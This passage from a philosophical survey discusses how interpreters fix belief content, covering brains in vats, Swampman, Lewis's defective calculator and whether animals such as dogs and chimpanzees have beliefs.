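Chalmers doubts both arguments. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), he replies to the first that a sceptic can avoid words like "brain" and "vat", which are Twin-Earthable. He defines someone as envatted if their mind receives its inputs from an artificial simulation of a world and sends its outputs back to that simulation. This definition uses no Twin-Earthable words. So even if Ruth can't truly think that she is a brain in a vat, she can truly think that she is envatted, and we can't rule out that we are.

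Chalmers objects to Putnam's claim about true beliefs. He argues that Ruth's word "tree" might be like "phlogiston", which referred to nothing even though its use had causes.

### Chalmers on why Ruth is mostly right

Chalmers nevertheless thinks that Ruth's beliefs are mostly true, and his argument doesn't assume any theory of reference. It starts from three things we might find out about our own world.

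- Physicists might discover that particles are made of bits, and that a computation underlies all of physics.
- Beings outside space and time might have created the physical world.
- Our minds might be outside physical space, as Descartes thought, and exchange signals with our bodies.

None of these discoveries would show that there are no trees. We would learn from the first what trees are made of, much as we did from quantum mechanics. Many people already believe some version of the second or third and also believe in trees. Ruth's situation, described from the inside, is that all three are true and the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. If learning that we are in the same situation shouldn't make us give up our belief in trees, Chalmers sees no reason to call Ruth's belief false. She is wrong only about deeper matters, such as whether anyone designed the trees.

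Chalmers agrees with the obvious objection that a simulated tree isn't what *we* call a tree, but Ruth's word "tree" stands for what she has lived among. The argument assumes that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to be what physics consists of, regardless of what machine runs it or why anyone built that machine. The computation must also be connected in the right way to somebody's experiences. If nobody were connected to the village, it would be only a simulation, so the argument doesn't assume that simulations are always as good as the real thing.

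Another objection is that Ruth seems obviously deluded if she thinks she is out in the sun while her brain is in a dark laboratory. Chalmers answers with Descartes' picture of the mind, on which the truth of such a belief depends on what your mind is connected to rather than where it is. If that picture were correct, an angel who inspected your mind would find no sun shining on it, but you could still be right that you were out in the sun.

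Some of Ruth's beliefs are not so easily made true. On Chalmers's view, "friend" probably isn't Twin-Earthable, so Ruth's belief that she has friends is true only if somebody is there, either another brain connected to the village or a conscious part of the program.

The results also change with the history of the case:

| Whose beliefs | Present surroundings | The past |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, connected all her life to a simulation that covers her world's whole history | mostly true | mostly true |
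| Hannah, connected last night after an ordinary life | mostly false | mostly true |
| Someone created last night with false memories, along with a new simulation | mostly true | mostly false |
| Someone whose orderly experiences have no cause and are a vast coincidence | mostly false | mostly false |

Chalmers explains the difference between Ruth and Hannah by saying that each woman's ideas of the world are anchored to the surroundings where she has spent most of her life. In the last row, nothing causes the experiences of trees, so "tree" has nothing to stand for. This is the only case in which Chalmers thinks someone is wrong about nearly everything outside their own mind.

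The argument is weakest where it assumes that Ruth's word "tree" can stand for whatever plays the part of trees in her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a relevant disagreement. Putnam thought we could discover that cats are robots, and that our word "cat" would then have referred to robots all along. Other philosophers hold that a word for a natural kind refers to nothing unless the things we apply it to share the right sort of nature. On that view, Ruth's word "tree" might refer to nothing, in which case she would have no belief about whether there is a tree ahead. Hanley (2016) also argues from the meaning of kind terms, and concludes that Chalmers's view may be attractive in other ways but doesn't cure scepticism.

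One might also object that trees have to be arranged in space, and nothing in the computer need be in front of anything else in the way that a tree is in front of a walker. Chalmers replies that spatial words may work like "water" and stand for whatever relations cause our experiences of things being near, far or in front. More generally, he holds that the truth of our beliefs requires little beyond the right pattern of causes and the right connection to minds. If he is right, a good simulation meets these requirements. If being a tree requires anything more, Ruth may never have come across a tree.

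### A stranger on a train

Siantonas regards the crude rule of maximising truth mainly as a toy model, and discusses two recent replacements. Timothy Williamson proposes choosing the interpretation on which the subject knows the most, while Robert Williams proposes choosing the one on which the subject is most rational.

A variation on Grandy's party shows how maximizing knowledge and maximizing truth can lead to different interpretations in ordinary life. Nora is sitting opposite a stranger on a train. She thinks she can read people's lives in their faces, and decides that he is a dentist, grew up in Wales, has three sisters, plays the oboe, can't eat shellfish and is called Martin. She is wrong about all six things, but by coincidence they are all true of a man asleep in Aberdeen, whom she has never met or heard of. She can also see that the stranger is wearing a green scarf and reading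 a newspaper.

| | If "he" is the man opposite | If "he" is the man in Aberdeen |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's six guesses | 0 true | 6 true |
| The two things she can see | 2 true | 0 true |
| True beliefs | 2 | 6 |
| Beliefs that are knowledge | 2 | 0 |

Nora is obviously thinking about the man opposite. An interpreter who counts true beliefs gets this wrong. Counting knowledge instead gives the right answer, because six lucky guesses about a man in Aberdeen wouldn't be knowledge. Maximising rationality also works, because what Nora sees gives her a good reason to believe that the man opposite is wearing a scarf, and no reason to believe it of anybody in Aberdeen. Jackman's weighted version of truth charity can also get the right answer, since Nora would give up her beliefs about the oboe and the shellfish long before her belief that the man is sitting opposite her.

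### Knowledge and rationality in the vat

It is harder to say what these principles imply about Ruth. On the tree reading, she doesn't know that she has hands, because she has none. Siantonas thinks maximising her knowledge might therefore favour the reading on which she is thinking about her own experiences, since she seems to know a lot about those. Chalmers is inclined to think that people in a simulation would know as much about their world as we do about ours, in which case the computer reading would also attribute a lot of knowledge to Ruth. Either result would be awkward for Williamson, who thinks massive error is a real possibility that we have fortunately avoided.

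Siantonas suggests that a defender of Williamson might reply that nobody has shown how to reinterpret all of Ruth's beliefs as beliefs about her experiences. The defender could add Williamson's argument that people know their own experiences less securely than they think. If these points rule out any reading that gives Ruth much knowledge, the interpreter might conclude that most of her words refer to nothing and that she has few beliefs. Siantonas finds this hard to accept, partly because Ruth presumably has beliefs about what she believes, and a huge number of these would then be wrong.

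Under Robert Williams's principle, the result depends on what rationality is. If it means tending to believe things when they are true, Ruth is more rational on the computer reading. If it means responding sensibly to how things seem, she is as rational as we are on either reading, so the principle allows her beliefs to be mostly false but does not require it.

### Siantonas on dispositions to know

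Siantonas proposes a third rule, which is to choose the interpretation on which the subject is best disposed to know things. Siantonas argues that a belief stores information for later use. If you believe that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, you will go on believing it without rechecking, so the belief serves its purpose only if it couldn't easily have been false. Siantonas infers that belief aims at knowledge. Concepts and habits of thought last even longer than single beliefs, and we use them to form new beliefs in all sorts of circumstances. We should therefore judge them by how much knowledge they would produce in normal circumstances, not by how well they are doing now.

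The difference between Siantonas's rule and Williamson's principle can matter outside the vat. Suppose a woman drives through a district where a film company has put up hundreds of wooden barn fronts. She happens to look at the only real barn and thinks "That's a barn". She doesn't know that it is, because she could easily have been looking at a front. Her word "barn" surely doesn't change its meaning while she is in the district. On Siantonas's rule, it means what it did before, because in normal places she gets knowledge by using it for barns.

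To apply the rule to Ruth, the interpreter asks what her concept of a tree would do for her in normal circumstances. People normally have the experience of seeing a tree because light from a tree has reached their eyes, and this link isn't accidental, since eyes and the visual parts of the brain evolved together. Ruth's experiences need a special explanation involving a computer, so her circumstances are abnormal and don't count, even for interpreting her. If she had the same experiences in a real village, nine of her ten beliefs would be true on the tree reading, with the robin as the only mistake. On the computer reading, hardly any would be true, because there would be no such computer. Her concept is therefore a concept of trees, and in the vat only two of her ten beliefs are true.

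Siantonas has to explain why the rule doesn't credit Ruth with thoughts she doesn't have. Suppose the programmers made up a woman called Sally for the simulation, and a real woman called Sally who looks just like her happens to be standing near the vat. Williamson uses cases like this to argue that knowledge fixes reference, because Ruth knows nothing about the real woman and clearly isn't thinking about her. But if Ruth had lived a normal life with the same experiences, she would have met a real Sally, who might have been this woman. So Siantonas's rule seems to imply that Ruth is thinking about her.

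Siantonas replies that a concept of a particular person needs a history with that person. Someone who has caught sight of Sally can compare later sightings with the first and gradually learn more about her. Ruth's experiences aren't tied to any one woman. In a normal life, anyone who looked like Sally could have caused the same experiences, so Ruth's concept wouldn't reliably give her knowledge about any particular woman. The biography of Wellington is different because it contains a lot of detail that fits only him.

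The rule depends heavily on what counts as normal. Siantonas explains this through the evolution of human brains, which works for Ruth if hers is a human brain put in a vat. A brain that came together by chance would have no such history, and the same problem arises with Swampman. Burge has defended a similar view of perception, on which an experience gets its content from the surroundings that explain why creatures have experiences of that kind. But Siantonas notes that Burge was discussing brains recently put in a vat, like Hannah's, so it isn't clear what Burge would say about Ruth.

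### Whether intuitions about Ruth are evidence

Siantonas counts it as an advantage that this rule makes Ruth mostly wrong, because most people think she is. Terence Horgan likewise rejects Chalmers's view partly because of what he calls a Cartesian intuition that such a brain is mostly mistaken. Chalmers, who replies to Horgan in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, used to find it obvious that brains in vats were massively deceived, but gave up the idea because of the argument about what trees might be made of. That argument also relies on intuitions, about what we should say if physics turned out to be computation. Chalmers holds that theories of reference should be fitted to our judgements about cases, not the other way round. So both sides accept intuitions as evidence but start from different ones.

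Ruth may seem wrong partly because of how people ask about her. When we ask "Is Ruth right that there is a tree ahead?", we use our own word "tree", and nothing in front of the vat is what we would call a tree. Asking the same question about Oscar's twin and his water would mislead us in the same way. It is better to ask how people would correct themselves. If we learned that we had always been like Ruth, we might say that there had never been any trees, or that trees had turned out to be very strange. Bert's reply to his doctor was useful evidence because it showed how he corrected himself. Chalmers expects that we would be surprised for a while and then go on talking about trees. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about what people would say in a situation that none of us has good reason to think we are in, and Davidson was right to be wary of such guesses.

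What a principle implies about Ruth is therefore not enough reason to reject it. Counting true beliefs also fails for Nora on the train, where nobody disputes the answer, so Ruth's case isn't needed to show that the method is bad. Siantonas's rule agrees with the common intuition about Ruth, but this gives it little support, because the result depends on classifying her whole life as abnormal in advance. The case of the driver among the barn fronts supports the rule better.

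Hannah's case is a fairer test. Chalmers, Burge and Siantonas have very different theories, but all of them imply that she is wrong about the tree on her first morning in the vat. A principle based only on the current causes of her experiences would imply that she is right, which is a good reason to reject it.

Several principles might give the same results for Nora and Hannah but different results for Ruth, even though everyone agrees on the physical facts, including what the computer does and how Ruth's brain responds. If the principles that make up our idea of belief don't settle what her word "tree" stands for, an interpretivist can conclude that there is no fact about whether she is right, as with the tie over whom Charles meant by "Caesar".

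## Swampman and the defective calculator: whether history and kind matter

Ruth had spent her whole life in her village, and she had a human brain inherited from human ancestors. In 1986 Davidson imagined someone with neither a personal past nor ancestors. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and behaves so much like Davidson that nobody can tell the difference. He greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation.

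Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman has any thoughts. In the passage that Language Log's *Retraction Watch* quotes, he points out that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and can't remember the house. That much is hard to dispute, but Davidson also argued that Swampman didn't learn the sound "house", or any other sound he makes, in a context that would give it the right meaning, "or any meaning at all". If the simplest thoughts are about whatever has regularly caused them, Swampman's are about nothing, because nothing has caused them yet.

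Davidson thought Swampman would lack thoughts only at first. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, which argues that Swampman does have thoughts, quotes Davidson's remark that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history.

### The first moment and a year later

Suppose Swampman appears facing a bog and walks round it. The table shows what each principle implies about him then and after a year in Davidson's house.

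| | First moment | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Truth charity | Ordinary beliefs about bogs, water and houses, mostly true | The same, and some true memories |
| Reference charity | No beliefs about bogs, water or houses, because his words have no history | Beliefs about the things he has since met or heard about |
| Shared-meaning charity | The ordinary English concepts, if he only has to be willing to follow other speakers; none, if he has to have learned from them | The ordinary English concepts |
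| Principle of humanity | A belief about the bog; beliefs about Davidson's friends only if his position is just how things seem to him | Beliefs about both |
| Rationalisation | Whatever beliefs and desires give him a reason to walk round the bog | The same, for whatever he is doing by then |

Davidson's verdicts match those of reference charity. Under the principle of humanity, the bog and Davidson's friends get different verdicts. Light from the bog reaches Swampman's eyes, so he has the causal connection with it that Paul lacked with the man in the garden, but he has no such connection with the friends until he meets them.

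The word "I" is a problem for truth charity. Swampman has thousands of apparent memories of Davidson's life, which are true if his "I" refers to Davidson. Only a few of his beliefs, such as "I am standing in a swamp", are true if it refers to Swampman. An interpreter who just counted true beliefs would conclude that "I" refers to Davidson, who is dead. Jackman's weights should prevent this, since someone who learned what had happened would presumably give up the memories before the belief that he was the one standing there.

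### Dispositions and past use

Jerry Fodor thought it obvious that Swampman has thoughts. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* reports his explanation, which was that Swampman shares Davidson's dispositions. Water has never caused Swampman to say "water", but it would, so he means water by the word. But Oscar and his twin also share their dispositions. If each would call either liquid "water", it is hard to see why they should mean different things by the word.

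The paper proposes that interpreters use both past use and dispositions as evidence, and give more weight to past use where there is any. Oscar has always used "water" for H2O, and this outweighs his disposition to use it for XYZ. Swampman has no past use to outweigh his dispositions. Having no history with water is different from having a history with some other liquid, and the paper argues that Davidson treated the two alike.

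The paper also argues that interpreters routinely use what people say later to work out what they mean now. If Swampman spends the next year calling water "water", we can take him to have meant water from the start. This part of the argument is weaker. Suppose that an hour after he appears, someone puts him on a rocket to Twin Earth, where he applies the word to XYZ for the rest of his life. It would be strange if the rocket's destination settled what he had meant before he left. His dispositions at the time are a better guide, and the paper relies on those as well.

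A second Swampman appears 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet and never has any contact with Berkeley or a toaster. The paper suggests that he can still think about toasters, because what makes something a toaster is what it does. He can't think about Berkeley, though his word "Berkeley" might work as "Prometheus" does for us. An interpreter therefore needn't treat all of Swampman's words the same way.

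### Evolutionary history

Ruth Millikan described an accidental double in 1984, before Davidson did, and denied that it had beliefs, hopes or fears. Davidson's worry was that Swampman had learned nothing, whereas Millikan explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that her main concern was that the double had not evolved.

Her theory is teleological, meaning that it explains a state's content by what the state is for. Biologists say that eyes are for seeing because seeing helped our ancestors survive, which is why we have eyes. An eye can also open a door with a retinal scanner, but that isn't what eyes are for. A broken eye is still for seeing. In the same way, a false belief can still be about rain if the state that produced it is for keeping track of rain. The theory therefore has an account of mistakes, which an interpreter needs to tell a mistake from an unusual meaning.

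Swampman didn't inherit his eyes and brain from ancestors they helped, so on Millikan's theory they have no function. Millikan writes that if his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore doesn't think. A year in Davidson's house would give him a history of learning but no ancestors, so he still wouldn't think on this theory, though he could on Davidson's.

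This might be only a dispute about the word "thinking". Millikan recalls William James's story of campers arguing about a man who circles a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him. They disagree about whether he has gone round the squirrel. He has been north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. Usually the two happen together, and when they don't, we can use "go round" as we please. Swampman likewise has some of the usual features of a thinker without the others.

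Millikan's answer depends on whether Swampman and human beings form a real kind, which is a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that examining some of them tells us about the rest. Human beings are a real kind because they copy their genes from a common stock and have faced similar pressures. Davidson and Swampman are also a real kind, because they have the same inner structure. We could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which we couldn't learn by examining other people. But it doesn't follow that Swampman and the rest of us are a real kind, and Millikan argues that we aren't. In her view, human psychology is about human beings, so it doesn't apply to him.

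She accepts that we can infer that Swampman probably salivates at food, since humans do, Davidson is human, and Swampman is just like Davidson. But she points out that no causal connection between Swampman and humanity underlies this inference. The missing connection is a good reason to keep him out of the human species but a weaker reason to deny him beliefs, since a doctor could use the same inference to treat his headache, and a friend could use it to predict what he will do that evening. Someone who doesn't already think that biological function defines beliefs may not see what Swampman lacks.

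*Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues who want to explain the mind in scientific terms. Swampman was the most important factor keeping them from adopting a teleological theory. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* suggests, as a compromise, that a good teleological theory needs only a causal reason for a structure's continued presence, provided that the reason gives the structure a function. Swampman's heart might meet this condition soon after it starts beating, because its pumping keeps him, and so the heart, in existence.

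### Whether history can replace charity

David Papineau hoped that a teleological theory would also avoid the limits that charity puts on error and disagreement. If everyone is mostly right, as Davidson held, two people can't disagree about most things. A theory based on what beliefs are for seems to avoid these limits, because a thing can have a purpose and fail at it nearly every time.

An example shows how far this freedom goes. Suppose that thin dark shapes in the grass put our ancestors into a state that made them jump back. One shape in ten was a snake, and a bite would have been 100 times as bad as the effort of a jump. Ten jumps therefore prevented a harm ten times as great as the effort they took, so the state was worth having. On a theory like Papineau's, the state is about snakes, because jumping back helped only when there was a snake. It was therefore false nine times out of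 ten. An interpreter who uses truth charity would take the state to be about thin dark shapes, which makes it true every time.

But the snake had to be there sometimes, or jumping back would have been wasted effort and its usefulness couldn't explain why the state survived. So the theory allows that Ruth is wrong about every tree in her village, but not that all her ancestors were wrong about trees too. It still limits error, but the limit is looser and applies to the past instead of the present. Some limit on disagreement also remains, since people who inherit the same states inherit what those states are about.

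Daniel Laurier reaches a similar conclusion in the 1994 paper *Pangloss, L'Erreur et La Divergence*. After distinguishing half a dozen forms of the problem of radical interpretation, Laurier argues that Papineau's approach isn't radically different from those based on charity. Laurier also suggests that the limits on error and disagreement are unavoidable and needn't worry us. The snake example supports the point about error, because a species that had always been wrong about everything that mattered to it would be hard to describe as having beliefs at all, whichever theory we used.

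### Siantonas on the bog

Siantonas used human evolution to define normal circumstances for Ruth, and judged her concepts by the knowledge they would give her in those circumstances. Swampman has no evolutionary history, but he has working parts. Light from a bog enters his eyes, signals pass to his brain, and his legs take him round it. His normal circumstances are those that need no special explanation. Floating over the bog would need one, and so would seeming to see a bog that was only a mirage. In normal circumstances, he gets the most knowledge if his concept is of bogs, so he believes that there is a bog in front of him.

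This assumes that Swampman has a system for representing the world. Siantonas leaves room for teleological theorists to deny this, but tentatively disagrees with them. A broken power cable is for carrying electricity, but it can work as a belt if somebody ties it round their waist. Similarly, Swampman's brain can work as a system for representing the world even if that isn't what it is for. To do so, it only has to take in information and produce suitable behaviour in a complex and open-ended way.

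A teleological theorist might reply that nothing in Swampman could malfunction without a purpose, so he could have no false beliefs. Siantonas answers that the interpreter judges the system as a whole. Someone who thinks that Toronto is the capital of Canada has a false belief within a system that otherwise works well, and so could Swampman.

Siantonas also considers a brain that appears by chance inside a vat, already connected to a computer like Ruth's. It has no ancestors and no eyes, so its normal circumstances involve only the vat and the computer. Siantonas concludes that it thinks about virtual chairs, which are states of the computer, though it is wrong about much else. Such a brain could be an exact duplicate of Ruth's, connected to the same program, but Ruth would be thinking about real chairs and the other brain about virtual ones. On this theory, something can think without having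 ancestors, but ancestry can still determine what a thinker's thoughts are about.

### A number in register 17

Lewis did not have to agree with Davidson or Millikan, because on his theory a belief is a state with certain typical causes and effects. Swampman's states would affect one another and his behaviour just as Davidson's did. But "typical" means typical of a kind, so an interpreter has to decide whom to group Swampman with. He does not belong to our species as Millikan defines it. But Lewis, in a passage that Elliott quotes, included even merely possible people if they were similar enough in anatomy and lived under similar laws of nature. If anatomy determines the grouping, Swampman can be grouped with us.

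Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, uses a defective calculator to explain why he needed kinds. The Texas Instruments 58C was a mass-produced calculator. When one was in a certain physical state, S, it had the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. S counted as storing that number because of what it did in the machine. A 58C with a factory defect can also be in state S, but S doesn't do there what it does in the others. If this were the only calculator in the world, there would be no reason to say that S stored the number. Lewis thought we would still be right to say that the number is in register 17, because the machine is a 58C.

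A history-based theorist could agree, because the makers designed S to store the number. The two views differ if lightning produces ten thousand such calculators in a swamp, one of them defective. On Lewis's view, S still stores the number in all of them. On a view like Millikan's, S stores nothing in any of them, at least until somebody uses them.

Lewis applied the lesson to Karl's belief that he is a fool. Suppose that in 990 people out of 1,000, a brain state F makes them ask for advice and apologise for their opinions. In the other ten, including Karl, it makes them give advice and interrupt. An interpreter who looked only at Karl would say that F is the belief that he is clever. Lewis asked her instead to find the scheme for assigning attitudes to physical states that does best overall when applied to everybody. That scheme makes F the belief that one is a fool. Karl is in F, so he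 believes he is a fool, even though he gives advice and interrupts.

She could avoid this result by reading F one way in Karl and another way in most people. But Lewis thought a scheme should simply identify each attitude with a physical state. He also needed exceptions like Karl. Elliott mentions a 1974 letter in which Lewis warned that functionalists who ignore what is typical of a kind can't explain how an amputated brain has experiences, since its states no longer play their usual roles.

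### Duplicates of different kinds

Lewis wanted beliefs that are in the head, and his interpreter gave Oscar and his twin the same ones. Yet internal duplicates can differ even on his theory if they belong to different kinds:

| Who is in state F | What F does in most of the kind | What he believes |
|---|---|---|
| Karl | Makes them ask for advice | That he is a fool |
| Karl's duplicate on a planet where everyone's brain works like Karl's | Makes them give advice | That he is clever |
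| Karl's duplicate from a swamp, if he is the only one of his kind | Makes him give advice | That he is clever |

The last row shows how much depends on the choice of kind. If the interpreter groups the swamp duplicate with human beings, the duplicate believes he is a fool. Karl belongs to many kinds, including human beings and the one person in a hundred whose brain works like his. In an earlier paper, "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", Lewis had suggested that the kind should preferably be a natural one, such as a species, and one in which the subject isn't exceptional. For Karl these preferences conflict, because he is exceptional in his species and ordinary in the smaller group. Lewis admitted that his criteria would not settle every hard case. He also allowed that human brains might turn out to differ so much that Karl's kind contained only Karl and the ways he might have been, in which case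 the interpreter would be back to interpreting him alone.

When several schemes tie for best, or it is unclear which kind to use, Lewis accepted that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. Suppose two schemes tie, and Karl wants fame on both but believes he is a fool on one and clever on the other. Lewis allowed us to attribute only the desire for fame, which the schemes share, or, "more daringly", to attribute both beliefs as well. We still shouldn't attribute a single belief that he is both a fool and clever, because neither scheme includes it. Lewis compared this to inconsistent fiction. Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another, so a reader can say either that Watson was wounded somewhere or that he was wounded in both places.

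### Why should other people matter?

Karl might well object that whether he thinks he is a fool is a fact about him and doesn't depend on what goes on in strangers' heads. Bert's belief about arthritis also depended on other people, but he was willing to let them correct his use of the word. Karl needn't defer to others of his kind, or even have met any of them.

Lewis took this seriously. He thought any theory like his has to respect two intuitions: that a mental state can sometimes fail to do what it usually does, and that Karl's mental states depend only on how Karl himself is. He could see no acceptable way to respect both fully. On his compromise, F is a state of Karl's own brain, but whether it is the belief that one is a fool depends partly on other people. This dependence is limited, because most members of a kind can't be exceptions to what is typical of it.

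The compromise would be hard to accept if Karl's beliefs changed whenever the population did. Suppose an epidemic kills nearly everyone whose brain works in the usual way, and Karl's group becomes the majority. If only the living counted, Karl would go from thinking he was a fool to thinking he was clever, although nothing in his head had changed. Lewis can mostly avoid this, because his kinds include people as they might have been, and the victims might have lived. But Karl's opinion of himself then depends on people who do not exist.

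## The dog at the tree and the monkey at the gamble: animals without language

Kurt, Karl, Bert, Ruth and Swampman all seem to speak a language, so their interpreters could at least ask what "regnet" or "arthritis" stood for. With a dog, an interpreter has only its movements, its barks, and the facts about its body and surroundings. In a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window would say it thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

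According to *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, Malcolm held that a dog can think that the cat is up the tree, but that it would be odd to say the dog "has the thought" that the cat is there, since this implies that it has framed a proposition.

Davidson (1975) retold the story in "Thought and Talk", with a squirrel in place of the cat. He returned to the dog in "Rational Animals" and accepted that we have no better general way to explain what animals do than to attribute beliefs and desires to them. He still denied that they have any, but added that this was no reason to treat them less kindly.

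### The oldest tree in sight

The oak is the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, so the two beliefs are different. Davidson asks which of them the dog has, and finds it hard to make sense of the question. Nothing the dog does seems to favour one over the other.

One could reply that the dog has a belief about that particular tree, however it thinks of it. Davidson answers that the dog must still think of the tree in some way, and he doubts that it can think of it as a tree. Someone with the concept of a tree believes many general things about trees, such as that they grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn. There is no fixed list, but unless someone had a good number of these beliefs, we would have no reason to say that they had a belief about a tree. Davidson thinks we have no idea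 how to tell whether a dog has them.

Davidson used the same reasoning about people. *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich 1979) quotes a passage from "Thought and Talk" in which he wonders whether some ancients really believed that the earth was flat. Our earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star. It isn't obvious that someone who believed none of this was thinking about the earth at all.

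The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports Fodor and Lepore's objection that no two people have all the same background beliefs, so a strict version of Davidson's requirement would imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing. Davidson can reply that a large overlap is enough, but then the size of the overlap matters, and a dog might have some of the relevant beliefs. Its behaviour could show that it expects cats to run away, trees to stay where they are, and trunks to be too steep for it to climb. Davidson himself concluded only that there probably can't be much thought without language, and he needed another argument to show that there can't be any.

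### A missing coin

That argument has two steps. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief, and to have the concept of belief, it must have a language.

Davidson supports the first step with an example about surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, he has to notice that things turned out differently from what he believed, which means believing that his earlier belief was false. Merely believing one thing and then another isn't enough. Davidson thinks that anyone with such ordinary beliefs must be open to surprise, and so must have the idea that a belief can be mistaken.

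Davidson even allows that we might see this in a creature that doesn't speak. Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on earth and grows up alone, watched through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats a strange metal and tries to hammer it, but it won't bend. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect on them. But he doubts that a creature without language could be surprised in this sense.

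For the second step, Davidson uses the analogy of a person fixed to one spot, who could tell in which direction things lay but not how far away they were. To work out the distance, they would need to look from a second place. Davidson suggests that, in the same way, a creature gets the idea of a world independent of its beliefs only by comparing its reactions with another creature's, and that the two need language to do this. He admits he doesn't know how to prove it, and says only that he can't think of another way to arrive at the idea of objective truth.

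Most critics attack the first step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers thinks surprise needs only a mechanism that detects a conflict between two contents. If one part of the mind represents a coin in the pocket and another represents no coin there, the conflict widens the eyes and fixes attention on the pocket. The creature doesn't have to represent the fact that it had a belief. Robert Lurz objects to the second step. He argues that we attribute beliefs to dogs even if we are never justified in doing so, and that a creature without language might likewise attribute beliefs to another creature. To compare reactions, it would only have to make such attributions, whether or not they were justified.

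Davidson approached error from the interpreter's side. He held that "error is what gives belief its point", as Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*. Kurt's interpreter could ignore his beliefs as long as he was right about the weather, but had to consider them when he mistook a sprinkler for rain. This shows why she needs the concept of a false belief, but not that Kurt needs it, still less that the dog does. Ellis argues more generally that Davidson draws conclusions about what belief is from what an interpreter has to do, and says very little to justify this.

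A recent experiment bears on the first step. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues gave chimpanzees a choice between two boxes, one of which held food. Each chimpanzee received evidence for one box and chose, then received evidence for the other and could choose again. Some evidence was strong, such as seeing the food, and some was weak, such as hearing the box rattle when the experimenter shook it. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. They also responded when the experimenters undermined earlier evidence, for example by revealing that a stone had made the rattle.

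Carruthers's mechanism could explain why a chimpanzee switches when it sees food in the other box, because the two contents conflict. The response to the stone is harder to explain this way, since a box can contain both a stone and food. The chimpanzee has to stop treating the rattle as evidence that the box contains food. This comes close to what Davidson asked for, and the researchers concluded that chimpanzees evaluate their evidence reflectively. Davidson could answer that an animal can learn how well a rattle predicts food without having any idea of truth. But if he says this about every such result, it is unclear what a creature without language could do to show that it had been surprised.

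### Fido's bone

Stich uses a different dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and digs at that spot. The obvious explanation is that Fido wants the bone and believes it is buried there, and we explain people's behaviour in the same way. Stich thinks that, given how closely we are related to other mammals, it would be remarkable if beliefs and desires explained human behaviour but not theirs.

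However, Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the collarbone of a blue whale. He can't tell a real bone from a good plastic one covered in flavoured soya, and no one could explain the difference to him. We wouldn't say that a person who knew this little had beliefs about bones. The same goes for meat, yards and burying, so we seem unable to say what Fido believes.

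David Armstrong thought this was a gap in our knowledge that animal psychologists might fill after generations of work. He proposed that, until then, we should take our reports of dogs' beliefs to identify only the things those beliefs are about. In "Fido believes that his master is at the door", the words stand in for Fido's own concepts, which pick out the same man, the same door and much the same relation between them.

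Stich has two replies. The first is that ordinary belief reports don't work like this. Suppose Jones believes that the head of department is going to visit his class. Suppose also that, by coincidence, the people who visit his class are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda being born. It doesn't follow that Jones believes that the head has seen a panda being born. Armstrong could avoid this objection by inventing a new kind of report, but Stich's second reply is that research wouldn't supply the missing content either. Even if psychologists found a complete list of the shapes, textures and molecules that make Fido react as he does to bones, they couldn't say that Fido believes there is an object with those properties in front of him, because only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that.

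According to Stich, the trouble lies in how we assign content, because we can say what someone believes only if their beliefs form a network much like ours. He notes that Davidson required the background beliefs to be true, whereas Stich requires them to be shared. The two requirements nearly coincide if most of our beliefs are true, but they differ for a creature that has no false beliefs and lacks most of ours.

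Stich points out that if this argument showed that Fido has no beliefs, it would also show that a scientist of the distant future, whose theories we couldn't express, has none, which is absurd. But a belief that nobody can put into words has no obvious conditions for being true, and it is hard to call an inference good if its premises are neither true nor false. Stich's final answer to whether animals have beliefs is adapted from his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." His reason is that our concept of belief combines a role in producing behaviour with a content we can state. The beliefs of people we know have both, but Fido's states have only the role, and the concept doesn't settle which matters more.

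Our inability to put a belief into words doesn't seem to show that it isn't true or false. A cross on a rough sketch of the yard can show where a bone is even if no sentence matches the sketch exactly, and the sketch is wrong if the bone is somewhere else. Fido's belief could be like this. If he digs by the fence and the bone is under the rose bush, he has made a mistake, whether or not he has the concept of a fence. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, also reject Stich's argument, along with Davidson's. In the abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News, they say that the strongest version makes human belief too intellectual and so sets the standard for animals too high. They propose that belief comes in degrees. Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, takes a similar middle position, that animals can have simple thoughts. Glock finds Davidson's argument from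 the concept of belief unconvincing but thinks Davidson's other arguments show something about how far thought depends on language.

### What each principle attributes to the dog

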